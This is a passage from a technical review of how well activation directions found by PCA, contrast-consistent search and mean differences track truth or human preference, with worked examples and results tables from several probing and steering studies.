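Burns and colleagues expected PC1 to represent truth because the only obvious differences between the two texts are their final words and whether they are true. The first step removes the effect of the final words, which is much the same for every question. It doesn't remove the effect of truth, because "Yes" is right for some questions and wrong for others. They reasoned that the largest remaining difference should therefore be related to truth.

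Apart from rescaling the activations, the first two steps compute vᵢ − v̄, so the resulting direction is centred PC1. Centring makes sense here because the average difference is a nuisance and truth is part of the variation around it.

Across ten datasets and five models, PC1 gave the right answer 70.1% of the time. This scoring was generous, because Burns and colleagues assigned "yes" and "no" to the two groups in whichever way gave the higher accuracy. Asking the models directly and correcting for any bias toward one answer scored 67.2%, and a classifier trained on the right answers scored 83.7%. Burns and colleagues concluded that truth often lies along a high-variance direction in the activation differences.

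They also pointed out a weakness of using variance. A network could double its activations along one direction and halve their effect in the next layer without changing its output, but this might change the direction of PC1.

Their main method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), doesn't rely on variance. It trains a probe to give each text a probability of being true, with p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version. Training minimises the average of

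[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term of the CCS loss is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second keeps the probe from outputting 0.5 every time. Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would satisfy these conditions. CCS scored 71.2%, about one percentage point more than PC1.

### Arbitrary features and inserted words

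*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that any yes-no feature of the questions satisfies the CCS conditions perfectly. Suppose the questions ask whether film reviews are positive, and let h be 1 if a review mentions a dog and 0 if it doesn't. Take a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term of the CCS loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The second is also zero, because either h or 1 − h is zero. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss even though it detects mentions of dogs rather than positive reviews.

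A second theorem covers imperfect probes. For any probe and any division of the questions into two groups, another probe produces that division with the same loss (in a slightly corrected version of the formula). Neither theorem shows that training will find such a probe, or that a linear probe can compute it. The probe that training does find depends on the model, the prompt and the optimiser, and none of these guarantees that it tracks truth.

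The proof applies only to CCS. PC1 doesn't need a similar proof because its objective has no condition about truth. It finds truth only if truth varies more than everything else in the differences, so Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding distractions to the prompts.

The experiments used three models: T5-11B, T5-FLAN-XXL (a version of T5-11B trained to follow instructions), and Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters. In the simplest experiment, the model reads a film review followed by a statement that its sentiment is positive or negative. The researchers added an unrelated word to the end of each prompt, "Banana" for a random half and "Shed" for the rest. The positive and negative versions of a question end in the same word.

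In another experiment, the researchers added a character called Alice, an expert whom everyone agrees with, and randomly inserted either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". A subtler version used short texts about companies, animals, films and other topics. It never gave Alice's opinion of the current text, but worked examples explained that she dislikes capitalism and always answers incorrectly when the topic is a company. Finally, the researchers varied the instructions before questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. One version had no extra instructions, another asked the model to take each question literally and avoid myths, and a third gave these same instructions to a "Professor Smith".

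PC1 and CCS often failed together, but not always. The table gives the results for Chinchilla.

| Change to the prompt | PC1 | CCS |
|---|---|---|
| "Banana" or "Shed" | Finds the inserted word, with about 50% accuracy on sentiment | Finds the inserted word from many random starting points |
| Alice's stated opinion | Finds Alice's opinion | Finds Alice's opinion |
| Alice's dislike of companies | Still finds the correct topic | Follows Alice in almost half of the probes |
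| Extra instructions | Accuracy rises clearly | Accuracy rises less |

The distractions didn't always take over PC1. When Chinchilla classified texts by topic, PC1 still tracked the right answer, and the inserted words appeared only along the second component. The inserted words also affected T5-FLAN-XXL less than the other models, and the researchers had to repeat Alice's opinion several times to get a clear effect. They suspect that training on instructions made this model more robust. The models that Chen and colleagues aligned had also been trained on instructions, so they may be more robust than Chinchilla too.

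Farquhar and colleagues also couldn't say exactly which feature PC1 represented in the experiment with Alice's stated opinion, even though they had planted the distraction themselves. They acknowledge that PC1 may not track her opinion at all. The prompt contains "positive" or "negative" twice, once in Alice's statement and once in the answer, so PC1 may only reflect whether the two words match.

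### Cluster normalisation

Later research has fixed part of the problem and failed to reproduce another part. In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) ask why the "Banana" result occurs, since the word is the same in both versions of a question and subtracting one activation from the other should cancel it. They suggest that it doesn't cancel because the model also represents combinations of features, so the difference between "positive" and "negative" depends on the word that follows.

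Suppose this difference is 10 units along one axis when "Banana" follows and 4 units when "Shed" follows, while truth adds or subtracts 2 units along another axis. The average along the first axis is 7. Subtracting it leaves +3 for "Banana" and −3 for "Shed", a variance of 9. Truth produces a variance of only 4, so PC1 separates the examples by word.

Laurito and colleagues remove the distraction by subtracting a separate average for each group of similar questions:

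1. Average the two activations in each pair. One version is true and the other false, so truth should roughly cancel.
2. Use a clustering algorithm to group the pairs by these averages. In this example, it should put the "Banana" pairs in one group and the "Shed" pairs in another.
3. Within each group, subtract the average positive activation from the positive activations and the average negative activation from the negative ones, and rescale them.
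4. Calculate PC1 of the differences, or train CCS, as before.

In the example, the researchers would subtract 10 from the "Banana" pairs and 4 from the "Shed" pairs. This removes all variation along the first axis, so PC1 recovers the truth direction. They don't need to know in advance what the distraction is, as long as it divides the pairs into visible groups.

The table shows accuracy for Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. The last column is for a classifier trained on the right answers. The last two rows use CommonClaim, a set of true and false statements that includes many common misconceptions.

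| Experiment | PC1 | PC1, cluster normalisation | CCS | CCS, cluster normalisation | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | 51% | 81% | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Alice's stated opinion | 68% | 69% | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| No extra instructions | 66% | 66% | 66% | 65% | 81% |
| Professor's instructions | 79% | 79% | 76% | 76% | 81% |

Cluster normalisation largely repairs PC1 when the prompts contain inserted words, but it hardly helps PC1 when they contain Alice's opinion, even though CCS gains 21 points there. Cluster normalisation makes no difference to PC1 when the researchers change the instructions, because no distraction divides the questions into groups. Laurito and colleagues conclude that their method can't separate what a model knows from what a character such as Professor Smith would know.

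The trained classifier scored 81% with and without the professor's instructions, so the right answers were equally easy to read from the activations in both cases. But PC1 captured much less of this information without the instructions. Similarly, a preference direction could be easy to read with human labels, while PC1 could capture it under one prompt and fail to capture it under another.

Laurito and colleagues also couldn't reproduce the result of the experiment in which Alice dislikes companies. The first principal component was 100% accurate on company texts, and no CCS probe followed Alice. But the accuracy of the model's own answers on these texts fell from 96% to 39%. The researchers think model size probably explains the difference from the earlier study, because Chinchilla has ten times as many parameters as Mistral-7B and may represent Alice's attitude more clearly. Alice's stated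 opinion was also less distracting in the six models they tested than Farquhar and colleagues had reported.

### When the direction follows the answer letter

A researcher could remove inserted words and opinions, but a multiple-choice question needs labels for its answers. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether a direction follows the meaning of an answer or the letter that labeled it during extraction.

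One test used NormBank, a dataset of social situations in which a behaviour may be taboo, normal or expected. For example, cooking food on a boat is expected of the chef but taboo for the engineer. The prompt describes the situation, lists the options as A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected, and ends with "Answer:". For each pair of situations, the researchers took the activations at this last position and subtracted the one for the less acceptable situation from the one for the more acceptable situation. The direction is the average of these differences, so this tests the mean difference, not PC1.

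A further test kept the direction fixed and changed what the letters stood for. Suppose the direction comes from pairs of expected and taboo behaviours, and A now means expected, B taboo and C normal. If the direction represents the meaning "expected", steering should make A more likely. If it represents the letter, steering should still favour C, even though C now means normal.

Gao and colleagues used four models with seven to nine billion parameters, three pairs of labels, and up to 512 test pairs for each. They measured how much steering changes the log of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, then subtracted the effect of random vectors of the same length. A score of 4.6 means steering makes the ratio about 100 times larger.

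| A, B, C stand for | Score by original letter | Score by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (as in extraction) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

In the rows that change the original arrangement, steering mostly favoured the original letters. When all three letters had new meanings, as in the last two rows, steering moved the models slightly away from the intended answer. A researcher who tested only the original arrangement would miss this and conclude from the strong effect that the direction represents social acceptability.

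The options always appeared in the order A, B, C, so the effect could have come from their place in the list. Gao and colleagues therefore varied the order of the rows and replaced the letters with X, Y, Z or 1, 2, 3, which gave 108 combinations. The effect depended more on a label's place in its own sequence (C, Z and 3 are each third) than on its row. For Mistral-7B, the score was 2.02 by label, 0.35 by meaning and 0.16 by row. The effect fell from 4.68 with A, B, C to 0.97 with X, Y, Z and 0.32 with 1, 2, 3.

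Gao and colleagues isolated the component of the direction that most directly affects the choice between letters. It had 15.4% of the direction's squared length but produced 96.3% of the letter effect, while the rest of the direction produced 1%. Removing the component didn't make the direction follow the meaning any better. Cosine similarity therefore does not reliably predict the effect of steering with a direction, because the component responsible for that effect may barely affect the cosine.

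The letter effect also depends on where the researchers read the activations. When they took the direction from the end of the description, before the question and the options, the effect fell by 98%, but the direction also barely moved the answers toward the intended meaning. Halfway through the model's layers, the direction followed meaning slightly more than letters, and letters dominated only in later layers.

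These results varied by model and dataset. In Qwen2.5-7B, one of the four models, the direction followed meaning more than letters in the 108-combination test and on MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence implies another. In the other three, it followed the letters on both. On Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of actions labelled bad, ok or good, the four-model average favoured meaning under every new arrangement, but that experiment also used a different kind of pair and, for three of the models, earlier layers.

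Gao and colleagues also steered two Llama-2 models with published directions for three behaviours and compared the models' multiple-choice scores with their free answers. The refusal direction strongly increased refusal in the multiple-choice test but not in free answers. The sycophancy direction raised sycophancy in free answers by 1.1 points on a ten-point scale, while the multiple-choice score fell slightly.

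### Which problems apply to opposed system prompts

None of these studies compared a helpful system prompt with an unhelpful one, so we can only infer whether their findings apply to ICON² from how the methods work.

Chen and colleagues know which prompt is the good one. Burns and colleagues had no labels, so their method could find any feature that divided the questions into two groups, instead of truth. If someone added "Banana" to half of the Alpaca requests and "Shed" to the others, the mean difference would still point from the bad prompt to the good one, with only a small shift from the average effect of the words. The same is true of uncentred PC1 when the average difference is large.

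Centring removes the average, so centred PC1 has no such protection. Suppose the preference shift has an average length of 10 and a standard deviation of 3 (a variance of 9). Incidental differences between the prompts add a wording shift, perpendicular to the preference shift. Suppose its length is 8.5 for short requests and 1.5 for long ones. If half the requests are short, the wording shift averages only 5, but its variance is 12.25. If the two shifts vary independently, centred PC1 points along the wording shift, 90 degrees from preference. Uncentred PC1 and the mean difference are both about 27 degrees from preference.

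Even these two include the wording shift, and the remedies from research on truth can't remove it without also removing the preference shift. Burns and colleagues could subtract the effect of "Yes" and "No" because the true answer is sometimes "Yes" and sometimes "No". In ICON², the preferred behaviour is always on the same side, so subtracting the average would remove both shifts, and doing so separately for each cluster would remove even more of both. Cluster normalisation is therefore unsuitable for opposed system prompts, although it works well for inserted words.

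In the ICON² prompts, "helpless" and "dishonest" are more hostile in tone than their opposites and probably rarer in system prompts. The two general prompts differ in length, so the same request begins at a different position in the text, which could also affect the last token's activation.

ICON²'s requests have no answer options, so answer letters can't affect it directly. Both of its runs end in the same token, but this safeguard wasn't enough in Gao and colleagues' tests. Both prompts in each of their pairs had the same options and the same final "Answer:", and the direction still followed the letter, apparently because the model was about to write it. ICON² also uses the activation from just before the model answers. A "harmless" assistant might be about to write "I'm sorry" where a "harmful" one would write "Sure", and the direction could represent these openings more than the quality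 of the answer. The risk is probably greatest in late layers. ICON² steers Llama3-8B only in layers 10 to 20 of 32, which mostly avoids the depths where letters dominated in Gao and colleagues' tests, but its score for selecting instructions uses all the layers.

The problem of simulated characters applies most directly. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a capable model needs to represent what many different people believe, so a method that looks for the model's beliefs may find someone else's. The prompts in ICON² explicitly ask for a character, such as "a dishonest assistant". The difference between the two runs may then represent which character the model is playing, based on how people write about good and bad assistants. This could overlap with what users prefer, but an assistant that sounds helpful may still give advice that a user would reject.

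## How well such directions predict human choices

Researchers can check a direction against choices that people have already made. They run the model on two responses to the same request, score each response by the dot product of its activation with the direction, and predict that people chose the one with the higher score. Random guessing gets half the pairs right. Three studies come close to this test. They can show whether a direction predicts human choices, but they give only indirect evidence about the directions in ICON², because none computed its directions from opposed system prompts.

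### The model as a judge

The strongest support for PC1 comes from experiments in which a model compares two texts. In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) adapt the PC1 method that Burns and colleagues used to look for truth. They show the model two answers to a question, labelled Choice 1 and Choice 2, and ask which is better. They then write the reply themselves, ending it with "Choice 1" in one copy and "Choice 2" in the other. They record the last layer's activation at the final digit and compute PC1 as Burns and colleagues did, first subtracting the average for each digit so that the digit itself doesn't determine the direction.

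The main test used MT-Bench, a set of questions with pairs of chatbot answers that several people had compared. Maiya and colleagues treated the majority vote as correct. In Llama 3.1 70B, PC1 roughly separates the pairs in which people preferred the first answer from those in which they preferred the second. Its F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses, was about 0.8, where 0.5 is close to chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained on the human votes did about as well. Both did better than prompting the model and comparing the probabilities it assigns to "1" and "2".

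The human judges agreed with one another on 80% of the pairs, but scores above 0.8 are possible because a majority vote is more reliable than a single judge. If each judge matches a shared consensus with probability p, and their errors are independent, two judges agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.8 when p ≈ 0.89. By this rough estimate, PC1 is somewhat less reliable than one person, although F1 isn't the same as agreement.

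Maiya and colleagues repeated the comparison on six other datasets, using models from four families, ranging from 0.5 to 123 billion parameters. PC1 did better than prompting in every case except with the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. PC1 from a small model also usually beat prompting a much larger model from the same family. A classifier trained on 5,000 labelled examples did better still, especially on datasets about the quality of a text.

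They also computed directions on one dataset and tested them on the others. The table gives the F1 scores for Llama 3.1 70B, shown as a range where the score depended on which dataset the direction came from.

| Test dataset | What decides the right answer | PC1 from another dataset | Trained classifier from another dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEWSROOM | Human ratings of news summaries | 0.77 | 0.63–0.78 |
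| SummEval | Human ratings of summaries | 0.76 | 0.58–0.77 |
| HANNA | Human ratings of short stories | 0.70–0.71 | 0.59–0.71 |
| ROCStories | Which ending fits the story | 0.98–0.99 | 0.71–0.99 |
| MCTACO | Which answer makes sense | 0.95 | 0.67–0.96 |
| CaTeRS | Which event came first | 0.78 | 0.62–0.77 |

PC1's score depends on the test but hardly at all on the data used to compute the direction. A direction computed from questions about the order of events predicts human ratings of news summaries as well as one computed from other summaries. The directions are also similar, and most pairs have a cosine similarity above 0.7 once their signs match. Maiya and colleagues conclude that PC1 captures a feature of judgment that doesn't depend on the task.

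This supports using PC1 to read a model's judgment, but it also means that PC1 isn't a human-preference direction. It seems to represent whether the reply just given is right, whatever the question was. The preference comes from the question, "which is better?", and from the model's ability to answer it. If the question were which answer is ruder, the same direction would presumably pick out the ruder one. The human labels also depend on what raters were asked. Raters of the HANNA stories scored qualities such as surprise and complexity, and people don't always prefer the more complex story. Of these datasets, only MT-Bench directly measures which response people preferred.

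The trained classifiers transfer less well, and their directions have cosines near zero with one another. They could still rely on related information, because many different directions can fit the same labels when the activations have more dimensions (8,192 in Llama 3.1 70B) than there are training examples.

Maiya and colleagues also recomputed the MT-Bench directions at every layer of five models. The trained classifiers improved gradually and performed best about halfway through the model. PC1 stayed near 0.5 in the early layers, then jumped to about 0.8 at a single point in the first half. This jump came earlier in the larger models. Just before it, the activations already contain a useful direction that a trained classifier can find, but PCA doesn't recover it.

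They also removed the direction from the last token's activation at every layer and had the models judge again. The F1 score changed by at most 0.03 for any model, so the models don't seem to need this direction to judge, possibly because the activation comes from the digit itself, after the answer is already in the text. The direction may represent the model's reaction to a finished reply, while the model uses other features to choose one.

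PC1 was fairly robust. On the parts of the LLMBar dataset designed to mislead automated judges, both kinds of direction lost accuracy, but they lost less than prompting did on all but one part.

A language model can also have its own preferences, in that it reliably picks one task over another when offered both. A direction that predicts the model's choices would need a separate test against people's choices to count as a human-preference direction.

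### What the later components add

PCA can also start from pairs of chosen and rejected responses. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran two reward models on about 550,000 such pairs. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's activation from the chosen one's, then computed the principal components of the differences. They call the result a Decomposed Reward Model because each component can score responses like a small reward model. People labeled some of the pairs and GPT labeled others, so the components reflect both human and GPT preferences.

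They tested the first 100 components on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, and on RPR, which covers narrower criteria such as humour. As a baseline, they trained a single direction on the same pairs. The table gives the percentage of pairs each direction got right, with the rank of the best component in brackets.

| Test | Gemma-2B, trained | Gemma-2B, best component | Llama3-8B, trained | Llama3-8B, best component |
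|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, overall | 73.3 | 73.5 (1st) | 86.2 | 86.9 (1st) |
| RPR, overall | 71.4 | 73.5 (1st) | 85.3 | 83.9 (1st) |
| User-friendliness | 50.6 | 79.8 (10th, 27th) | 71.9 | 89.9 (11th) |
| Storytelling | 66.2 | 82.5 (13th) | 83.8 | 91.2 (6th) |
| Humour | 69.0 | 96.4 (10th) | 89.3 | 95.2 (8th, 38th) |
| Scientific rigour | 88.1 | 88.1 (35th) | 94.0 | 96.4 (1st) |

PC1 is the best single component overall and about as accurate as the trained direction. On particular criteria, a later component is often much more accurate. For humour in Gemma-2B, the tenth component is 96% accurate and the trained direction 69%. A single direction seems to capture what most pairs have in common and miss qualities that matter in only some pairs. Some of those qualities may conflict. The combination of components that best predicted choices about scientific rigour was negatively correlated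 with the one for general chat (−0.46).

The scores for the best components are somewhat inflated, because Luo and colleagues chose each component using the same pairs on which they report its score. The smallest RPR categories have only about 80 pairs. The best of 100 components unrelated to the choices would get about 65% of that many pairs right by luck, if the sign of each component could be chosen freely. Luck therefore can't explain a score of 96%, but it could explain part of the advantage in closer cases.

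Comparing principal components with random directions helps show how much PCA contributes. In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues used five labelled pairs per criterion to weight each of 100 directions. For Gemma-2B, the weighted components averaged 90.0% on RPR and the weighted random directions 84.8%, compared with 71.4% for the trained direction. Most of the improvement therefore came from having many directions and a few relevant labels, and PCA added about five points.

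The breakdown by component also used reward models, which developers had trained to tell preferred responses from rejected ones. This training probably makes preference one of the largest sources of variation in the last layer. Preference may not account for as much of the variation in an ordinary chat model's activations, so PC1 may not capture it as well. Luo and colleagues found that weighted components of a chat model, Gemma-2-9B, beat a trained direction on RPR, by 79.6% to 74.6%, but setting the weights again required labelled pairs.

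Luo and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect PC1 to match preference, but it doesn't hold. Preference training looks for the vector w that maximises the average of log σ(w · zᵢ), where zᵢ is the difference vector for pair i and σ turns a score into a probability. For small scores,

log σ(x) ≈ −log 2 + x/2 − x²/8

Averaging over the pairs gives

−log 2 + (w · m)/2 − (wᵀMw)/8

where m is the average difference vector and M is the matrix S + mmᵀ. Luo and colleagues assume that the differences are centred, which makes m zero and removes the middle term. Only the last term then depends on w, and it is negative. Among vectors of a given length, the best is the one along which the differences vary least, which is the opposite of PC1. The published derivation reaches the opposite conclusion because it leaves the constant in front of this term unspecified and treats it as positive.

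If m is kept, the middle term dominates when w is short, and the best w points along m. Preference training therefore supports using the mean difference, at least to a first approximation. Luo and colleagues describe the link to PCA as approximate, and their measurements don't depend on it. But PC1's accuracy in their experiments comes from how activations are arranged in those reward models, and the theory gives no reason to expect similar accuracy elsewhere.

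### Different people and different datasets

The best data on ordinary people's choices comes from two collections that record who made each choice. PRISM has 1,500 participants from 75 countries, who mostly discussed questions involving values. Community Alignment has 15,000 participants from five countries. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) ran a reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B on responses from both and tested how well several directions predict held-out choices.

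| Direction | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model's own scoring direction | 59.0% | 63.6% |
| Mean difference, chosen minus rejected | 59.1% | 63.8% |
| Trained classifier | 57.6% | 64.9% |
| Shared population direction | 63.3% | 70.5% |
| Population direction from PRISM | – | 59.8% |

The mean difference does better than chance, but it gets about four pairs in ten wrong on PRISM and more than a third wrong on Community Alignment. It is no better than the reward model's original direction. Eldagla and colleagues fitted one shared direction together with an adjustment for each person, then dropped the adjustments to get the population direction. This population direction is clearly more accurate, although its score of 70.5% comes from a single split of the data. In a separate experiment with five random seeds, the average for Community Alignment was about 67%.

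These figures are well below the 0.8 on MT-Bench, but the tests differ too much to compare directly. On MT-Bench, several people voted on each pair, which removes some of the disagreement. In PRISM and Community Alignment, the researchers predict one person's choice, and two people may reasonably choose differently.

A direction from one collection is also much less accurate on the other. The population direction from PRISM got 59.8% right on Community Alignment, more than ten points below the direction from Community Alignment itself and nearly four below the reward model's own. The drop isn't necessarily due to differences between the people, because the requests and responses differ too. Either way, the practical problem for a method such as ICON² is that a direction that fits one group's choices about one kind of request may not represent human preference in general.

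Differences between individuals mattered surprisingly little. Removing the personal adjustments changed accuracy on Community Alignment by less than 0.1 percentage points. For 60 people who were new to the model, the shared direction did slightly better on average than a direction adapted with 5 to 50 of their own choices. The method did detect differences when Eldagla and colleagues planted two groups with opposite preferences in the PRISM data, and its accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. They acknowledge that it could have missed individual preferences that are weaker or don't correspond to a direction.

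This result seems to conflict with that of Luo and colleagues, who found that extra directions helped a lot. But Luo and colleagues were predicting which response is funnier or more rigorous, so each test had its own criterion, while Eldagla and colleagues were predicting which response somebody liked, with the criterion left open. A direction may need to change more with the question than with the person choosing.

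Their results also complicate the use of cosine similarity as a measure of stability, because two directions made nearly the same predictions despite a cosine of only 0.37. These directions came from splitting the 941 eligible users into two non-overlapping groups. Population directions from different divisions of the same users' data had a cosine of 0.86. On the second group's choices, the first group's direction got 67.0% right and the second group's own direction got 67.2% right, and the two directions' scores had a correlation of 0.92.

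The explanation is that cosine treats every dimension equally, while the scores depend mainly on dimensions in which responses actually differ. For directions a and b, the correlation between scores is

aᵀSb / √(aᵀSa × bᵀSb)

where S is the covariance matrix of the difference vectors. Suppose the differences have a variance of 20 along one axis and 1 along each of two others, with no correlation between them. The directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.8) have a cosine of only 0.36, but their scores have a correlation of 7.2/7.84, or 0.92. A low cosine between two preference directions therefore doesn't show that they disagree about which response is better.

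Eldagla and colleagues also compared the population direction with directions for named concepts, including helpfulness. Of their experiments, this comes closest to checking a direction like those in ICON² against human choices. For the helpfulness direction, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write pairs of responses meant to differ only in helpfulness, and took the mean difference in activations. This direction's cosine with the population direction was 0.065, about four times the typical value for random directions, so the connection is probably real, but it is weak. Its cosine with the reward model's own direction, which predicts human choices less well than the population direction does, was 0.49.

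For the reason just given, the two directions' predictions could be more similar than their cosine of 0.065 suggests. The cosine also depends on which model wrote the contrast. When the researchers gave identical instructions to a second model for six of the concepts, the directions from the two models had an average cosine of 0.67, and those for "repetition" were slightly opposed (−0.25). Directions from two halves of one model's pairs had cosines of 0.85 to 0.99, so sampling error can't account for the difference between models. As with the system prompts, a contrast can be stable with one author but change considerably with another.

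### Predicting choices from the wrong feature

A direction can predict choices accurately for reasons unrelated to preference. When Eldagla and colleagues reproduced an earlier method for modelling individual users, they found that its published code stored each chosen response as plain text and each rejected one as a Python list, so the rejected responses reached the model with extra brackets and quotation marks. The method predicted about 98% of held-out choices correctly, but about 59% after the researchers gave both responses the same format.

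Testing on new pairs didn't expose the mistake because the new pairs had the same brackets. The method's directions had also collapsed into a single direction that detects the brackets, and this direction would have looked excellent in a stability test.

The features that remain in properly formatted data are harder to spot. In *DSPA*, Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) looked for them with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into a dictionary of simpler features. They used UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4. For each response, they measured the share of tokens on which each feature is active, then subtracted the rejected response's share from the chosen one's. They averaged these differences over the dataset, grouping them by which features were active in the request, because their method uses those features to decide how to steer.

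The Gemma-2-9B analysis covered the 50 features most strongly associated with chosen responses and the 50 most strongly associated with rejected ones. Another model, gpt-5-mini, described each feature from examples and sorted the descriptions into four categories. Fifty random features served as a baseline.

| Category | Associated with chosen | Associated with rejected | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
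| Discourse, such as polite openings and hedges | 28 | 34 | 15 |
| Content, such as topics and names | 7 | 5 | 18 |
| Grammatical words | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| Structure, such as list and sentence markers | 5 | 1 | 6 |

Features for managing the conversation are about twice as common among the preference features as in the random sample, and features about content are less than half as common. Only one of the 100 directly concerns safety. It responds to text about illegal or harmful activities and is the second most strongly associated with rejected responses.

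The averaging probably exaggerates this pattern. A feature for polite openings can be active in responses to any request, while one for cooking matters only when a request is about food. Even if cooking features strongly affected the choice between two recipes, they would add almost nothing to an average over all requests. Wedgwood and colleagues expect widely used features to rank highest for this reason, but their random sample doesn't correct for how often a feature is active. The mean difference averages in the same way, so it would also give more weight to conversational habits than to specific content.

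The descriptions are also rough. Nobody checked them systematically by hand, and polite phrases appear on both lists. The counts show that tone and phrasing differ between chosen and rejected responses, but not which tone the judge preferred.

### Length and formatting

A judge that seems to reward style may be rewarding length. The audit partly avoids this problem by using the share of tokens instead of their number, so a longer response doesn't automatically score higher on every feature. Wedgwood and colleagues also checked the text their method produces. On one benchmark, the steered Gemma models wrote slightly shorter answers than the original models, and the larger Gemma model's gains on another benchmark included coding and mathematics. This makes it unlikely that the method works by making answers longer. It doesn't show whether GPT-4 preferred longer responses in UltraFeedback, because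 the check covers only the steered answers.

Eldagla and colleagues tested directly whether length predicts human choices. On 66,540 held-out pairs, picking the response with more words matched the human choice 50.8% of the time, and picking the one with more characters matched it 49.6% of the time, so length was almost useless for predicting these choices. It could still help in other datasets, where the responses may differ more in length or the judges may have other habits.

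Another audit of UltraFeedback points to formatting. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) used a version of the dataset labelled by ArmoRM, the reward model that Chen and colleagues used to set their steering strengths. They trained a small adapter network to turn sparse autoencoder features up or down so that the model would favour the chosen responses. A language model then sorted the features into groups. "Style" covered punctuation, lists and markup, and "alignment" covered concepts such as honesty, ethics and safety.

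The researchers used the adapter's loss to measure how well it fitted the preference pairs, where lower is better. They then switched off its control of one group at a time. In a separate experiment, they trained a new adapter that couldn't use style features.

| Setting | Loss, Gemma-2-2B | Loss, Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| Full adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Alignment features switched off | 2.63 | 2.67 |
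| Style features switched off | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| New adapter without style features | 3.90 | 2.62 |

Switching off the style features hurt performance far more than switching off the alignment features. Ferrao and colleagues conclude that the adapter learned to treat presentation as a proxy for quality, which they call style-hacking.

The last row complicates this conclusion because, in the larger model, the adapter that could not use style features still achieved 96% of the original improvement. The preference pairs could therefore be fitted almost as well without these features, even though the first adapter relied on style. Style and substance may often occur together in the chosen responses, so either can predict the label. Some style features may also have escaped the filter, since agreement between the automatic sorting and human annotators was only moderate to good. In the smaller model,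 the new adapter achieved 70% of the improvement, so style was harder to replace.

Both audits found that presentation matters more than the topics and values in a response, but they differ on which kind of presentation. Wedgwood and colleagues found mainly conversational phrasing and few structural features, while Ferrao and colleagues emphasise formatting and punctuation. Their categories and methods differ, and neither set of labels came directly from people. Wedgwood and colleagues also rebuilt their method from 1,000 PRISM pairs and 1,000 from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, and it worked about as well. But their category counts cover only UltraFeedback, so they reflect GPT-4's preferences better than the public's.

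### When style is part of the preference

A defender of preference directions could reply that a direction that captures style has captured part of what people prefer rather than a contaminant, because people may want an answer that is polite, well organised and easy to read. A response that gives the right facts in one long, rambling paragraph is worse than one that sets out the same facts clearly. On this view, the audits describe human preference accurately, and calling the features "superficial" only expresses the researchers' idea of what people should care about.

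The reply is right that a feature about style isn't necessarily a proxy. Whether it is one depends on why it predicts the choice. Suppose people always choose the more accurate answer and don't care about layout, but the more accurate answer also has the clearer layout in 70% of pairs. A direction that represents layout will then predict 70% of their choices, about the same share as the best direction in Eldagla and colleagues' experiments, and it will do equally well on new pairs from the same source.

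Among pairs of equally accurate answers, the layout direction would still predict people's choices if they value clear layout for itself, but it would be right only half the time if layout is just a proxy for accuracy. When people know that the answer with the clearer layout contains a serious mistake, most of them should reject it if layout is only one of the things they want. But they may not notice the mistake, so a quick choice can favour an answer that the same person would reject after checking the facts.

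A proxy also tends to fail when somebody optimises for it. People may prefer an answer with a short list to one without, and still not like one made entirely of lists. Ferrao and colleagues' larger model is an extreme case. Its adapter fitted the preference pairs better than full training with the same objective, with a loss of 2.46 against 2.74. But when another model judged its answers, its win rate against a fixed baseline was 0.2%, compared with 34.7% for the original model. Removing the style features and retraining raised this to 5.6%, so style accounts for some of the drop but not most of it.

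## What steering results can show

If steering with a direction makes the model write responses that judges prefer, a real gain shows that the direction affects what the model writes. Accurate prediction of people's choices can't show this. The steering argument for preference directions goes further and concludes that the direction must encode preference.

But the argument also assumes that only a preference direction could produce the gain. A direction that makes the model choose its most likely next word more often might make the text more coherent and help it win more comparisons, even though the direction represents something like confidence. To interpret a gain, we need to know what other directions and other training data would have achieved.

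### The gains from ICON²

Chen and colleagues train their final model with DPO on the steered pairs and test it without steering. GPT-4 Turbo judges its answers on two benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2.0 compares them with GPT-4 Turbo's own answers, and Arena-Hard compares them with an older GPT-4's answers to 500 harder requests. The table gives win rates in percent, adjusted for answer length on AlpacaEval.

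| Source of the preference pairs | Llama3-8B, AlpacaEval | Llama3-8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2-7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen2-7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 2.7 | 10.0 | 3.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 12.7 | 9.5 | 16.3 | 11.2 |
| Five samples ranked by ArmoRM | 16.5 | 13.9 | 17.2 | 15.3 |
| Responses the model refined itself | 18.4 | 14.2 | 17.4 | 16.2 |
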